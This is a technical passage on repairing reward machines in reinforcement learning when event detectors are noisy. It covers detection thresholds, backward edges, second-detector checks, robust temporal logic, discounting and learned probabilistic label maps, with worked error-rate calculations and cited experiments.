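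### Moving the threshold

Many detectors give a score, which counts as a report only if it is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers α and raises β, at least if the scores vary.

Parac and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 on the coffee task, with noise on all three relevant sensors. Each sensor gives a yes or a no, which Bayes' rule turns into a probability of 0.8 or nearly zero. Every threshold from 0.01 to 0.79 therefore produces the same detector, with the same false positives, and every threshold above 0.8 produces one that never reports anything. This is why 0.7 worked and 0.9 did not. The experiment tested a learning agent, but it only compared a working detector with one that never reports, so it did not test the trade-off between false and missed detections.

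Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used a detector with graded scores. They trained a robot arm partly on videos of attempts that a learned simulator had generated. A vision-language model watched each video and judged whether the attempt had succeeded, and the robot learned only from the accepted ones. The model was too generous when it simply answered yes or no, so they accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

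| | Plain yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |

The false-positive rate fell from 44% to 11%, and the false-negative rate rose from 32% to 55%. Accuracy barely changed, from 25 correct out of 40 to 26, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown the drop in false positives. The sample had only 18 failures, so the new false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 35%.

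This trade-off suited the system because rejecting a success loses only one generated video, and Guo and colleagues generated 500 per task in each round. The robot's average success rate over five tasks rose from 46% to 87% in two rounds, compared with 75% when it trained on real successes alone. They did not train a second robot with the plain yes-or-no rule, so how much the threshold contributed is unknown.

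The same detector would be too unreliable for a latching machine. Guo and colleagues judge each attempt only once. If a machine ran a detector with an α of 11% at 20 points in an episode, and the errors were independent, the detector would report at least one false success in about 90% of episodes.

Goals and constraints may need different thresholds even when they share a detector. Suppose one robot gets a reward for reaching the office and another must never enter it. For a single reading, it makes sense to act on a report if the probability that it is true exceeds

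cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

For the first robot, a false positive gives an unearned reward of 1, while a miss adds another step at the door, which reduces the reward by about 0.01. The threshold should therefore be about 0.99. For the second robot, if missing an entry is ten times as bad as recording one that didn't happen, the threshold should be about 0.09.

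Latching complicates the second case because the formula covers a single reading, but the machine takes hundreds, and a false detection in any of them permanently records a violation. If the lower threshold raised the false-detection rate α from 0.01 to 0.05 per step, the chance of falsely recording a violation within 40 steps would rise from 33% to 87%. A low threshold is therefore acceptable only if its effect can be undone. One untested option is to use a low threshold to make the robot slow down and look again, and a higher one to record a violation.

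### Letting the machine go back

The reward machine for the coffee task has no edge from *has coffee* back to *no coffee*. Adding one requires a proposition that gives evidence that the agent has no coffee. "At the coffee machine" doesn't, because it is false everywhere else whether or not the agent has coffee. "Carrying coffee" would work, since it should stay true all the way to the office if the agent has coffee.

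Suppose one report of "carrying coffee" still advances the machine. The table shows how often the machine's state is wrong when the agent reaches the office after a long walk (40 steps in the first row).

| What sends the machine back | Agent has no coffee, machine says it has | Agent has coffee, machine says it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 0% |
| One contrary reading | 1% | 10% |
| Three contrary readings in a row | 3% | 0.1% |

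The last row offers a large benefit for a small drawback if errors are independent. Unlike the rule of three reports, a way back also helps with errors tied to a place. If something in one corridor always looks like coffee in the robot's gripper, the machine corrects itself three steps after the robot leaves the corridor. The robot could still earn a false reward only if the place that causes the error is within two steps of the office.

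An agent might collect an intermediate reward for fetching coffee, let the machine return to its earlier state, and collect the reward again. Parac and colleagues use extra rewards that avoid this. They assign each machine state a potential Φ and give an extra reward of γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), where γ is the discount factor. Going forward and back then gives a total extra reward of −(1 − γ) times the sum of the two potentials, which is a small loss.

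The event that returns the machine to an earlier state should also be one the detector reports without extra action from the agent. CookieWorld's machine had a way back from a wrong guess, but it required the agent to press the button again, which agents trained on perfect labels had never needed to do.

None of the experiments above trained agents on a machine with added backward edges. The closest test is of Parac and Ardon's belief update, which leaves the machine unchanged but can move probability back to earlier states. It outperformed hard tracking on GeoGrid's randomly flipped labels.

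### A check before the final reward

A backward edge can't help once the machine reaches *done*, because the episode is over and the agent has received its reward. The machine could instead enter an intermediate state, *claimed*, and wait for confirmation from a second detector, such as a scale under the cup or a person at the office.

If the second detector has the same α and β and makes independent errors, an agent that arrives without coffee after 40 steps gets the reward 0.3% of the time instead of 33%. The check also rejects 10% of real deliveries. Letting the agent try again fixes this, but if attempts are unlimited, a false claim has a 63% chance of passing within the first 100. A limit of three attempts is a reasonable compromise, with 3% of false claims passing and 0.1% of real ones failing.

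The second detector's independence from the first matters more here than its quality. If a tenth of the first detector's false positives have a cause that also triggers the second, the check lets through about 11% of them, instead of the 1% it would let through if the errors were independent. Querying the same model twice is the extreme case because, as Li and colleagues stress, its errors are correlated.

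Checking the vase a second time after every report would help at least as much. It would cut the chance of a false violation from 33% to 0.4% for the 40-step delivery, and from 99% to 5% over 500 steps. It would also add about five unnecessary checks in a full-length episode, which would be tedious for a person but fine if a second camera did them.

Checking the reward does not change the agent's memory. Li and colleagues trained all their agents with rewards that no false detection could trigger, which amounts to a perfect check, yet the agent with the hard tracker still took pyrite to the depot. Their experiment in effect tested this repair with learning agents, and the repair was not enough by itself.

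### Rules that survive one violation

Another option is to make false reports matter less by having each vase report subtract a penalty c from the agent's reward instead of ending the episode. Over 500 steps, an agent that breaks nothing would lose 5c on average, but it would lose reward at the same rate wherever it goes, so the false reports would no longer remove the difference in reward between careful and careless behaviour.

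False penalties give the agent an incentive to end the episode sooner. The expected false penalty is 0.01c per step, and breaking a vase adds an expected 0.89c. If the penalties were all that mattered, the agent would break a vase whenever that shortened the episode by more than 89 steps. Raising c doesn't change this figure, because it increases both penalties by the same factor. Adding 0.01c to the reward at every step would remove the incentive, provided that α is known and is the same everywhere.

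Tolerating a fixed number of reports is cruder. A rule that fails only at the eleventh report would wrongly fail about 1.3% of idle 500-step episodes, but it would let the agent break about five vases without failing.

Logicians have tried to build tolerance into "always" itself. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, replace true and false with five values. For "always p" on a sequence that never ends, they rank the possibilities from best to worst:

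1. p holds at every step.
2. p fails at only finitely many steps.
3. p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often.
4. p holds at only finitely many steps.
5. p never holds.

Robust LTL mainly addresses rules of the form "if the environment behaves, the system behaves". In ordinary LTL, the system may do anything once the environment misbehaves. Suppose a robot must avoid the vases as long as the corridor is always clear. One false report of a blocked corridor permanently removes that requirement. In robust LTL, if the corridor is blocked only finitely many times, the robot may touch a vase only finitely many times.

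That suits a burst of errors that eventually stops, such as those from a sensor warming up, but not a constant α. On an endless run, a detector that errs on 1% of readings will report infinitely many broken vases, so a careful agent gets the third value, the same as an agent that really breaks a vase every hundred steps. A 500-step episode can contain only finitely many violations, and the scale cannot distinguish one from fifty. Tabuada and Neider chose this coarse scale so that designers would not have to supply any numbers. Their work is on verifying and constructing systems, not training agents, so the case for using the logic as a repair here is theoretical.

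Discounting, like the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, makes later violations count less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a first violation at step t could be 0.99^(t−1) instead of a flat 1. At α = 0.01, an agent that breaks nothing still loses 0.50 on average, so discounting doesn't fix a poor detector, but it does relax the requirement on a good one. Keeping the expected false loss below 5% takes an α of about 0.0005, compared with 0.0001 for a flat penalty over 500 steps. But a vase that really breaks at step 300 then counts for only 5% as much as one that breaks at the start. The case for discounting as a defence against detector errors also rests on calculation.

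### Learning where things are

The remaining repairs improve the estimate that drives the machine. History-based tracking does this well, but training it requires the true machine state at every step.

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, avoid the need for true labels. Their agent builds a map. For every cell and every proposition, it keeps a probability b that the proposition holds there, and updates b after each reading:

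- After a report, b becomes b(1 − β) / [b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α].
- After no report, b becomes bβ / [bβ + (1 − b)(1 − α)].

The machine then runs on the map instead of the latest reading. A proposition is true on the map wherever b is at least 0.5. Evidence accumulates across episodes, and contrary readings lower b again.

Here is how this would work for coffee in the 108-cell office building, starting from the knowledge that two cells have a coffee machine.

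| Readings of each cell | At least one empty cell marked as coffee | A given coffee machine missing from the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.001% |

Once the map is correct, the machine makes no more false advances, however long the episode lasts. Additional steps then provide more evidence, whereas in an unrepaired machine they only increase the chance of a false advance.

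The agent also learns the reward machine, using true rewards from the environment. If the map changes noticeably, the algorithm discards the machine, the learned action values and the stored counterexamples, and starts again. Verginis and colleagues prove that it converges to an optimal policy if the map is correct from some episode onwards and episodes last at least 2^(|M|+1)(|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of cells and |A| the number of machine states. For the office building and a four-state machine, that is about 3 × 10³³ steps. This length is sufficient but not necessary, and their experiments with floor plans of houses used at most 1,000 steps.

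In those experiments, Q-learning agents had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to a kitchen, in 75 floor plans with five runs each. Agents that updated their maps learned faster than agents that kept a random initial map. Verginis and colleagues left 12 of the floor plans out of that comparison because learning a machine from the random map took too long. The test conditions were favorable, since the simulated readings followed exactly the error rates that the algorithm assumed. No cell had, for example, a reflection that raised its error rate.

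Parac and colleagues point out that the method has to keep track of repeated visits to the same state, which is awkward when states are continuous. Verginis and colleagues suggest grouping situations in which the same propositions hold, but an agent can't form those groups until it knows the labels it is trying to learn. Moving objects would also cause trouble unless the state includes their positions.

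The map also fails when a detector is always wrong in one cell, because each false report pushes b closer to 1. Verginis and colleagues show how bad the result can be on a grid of two rows and five columns. Coffee is in the second cell of the top row, the office is in the fourth cell of the bottom row, and the two cells to the left of the office are obstacles. The detector's only mistake is that it always reports an obstacle in the empty cell above the office.

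An agent can fetch the coffee, walk two cells right and step down into the office. The labels after the start are coffee, nothing, obstacle, office, and the true reward is 1. It can also fetch the coffee, walk one cell right, step down onto a real obstacle and then go right into the office. The labels are again coffee, nothing, obstacle, office, but the true reward is 0. (The paper's own second route crosses both obstacles; this one makes the two sequences match step for step.)

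No reward machine can give different rewards for identical labels, so adding states, backward edges or tolerance for violations would not help. The agent needs another sensor or a proposition that distinguishes the two cells.
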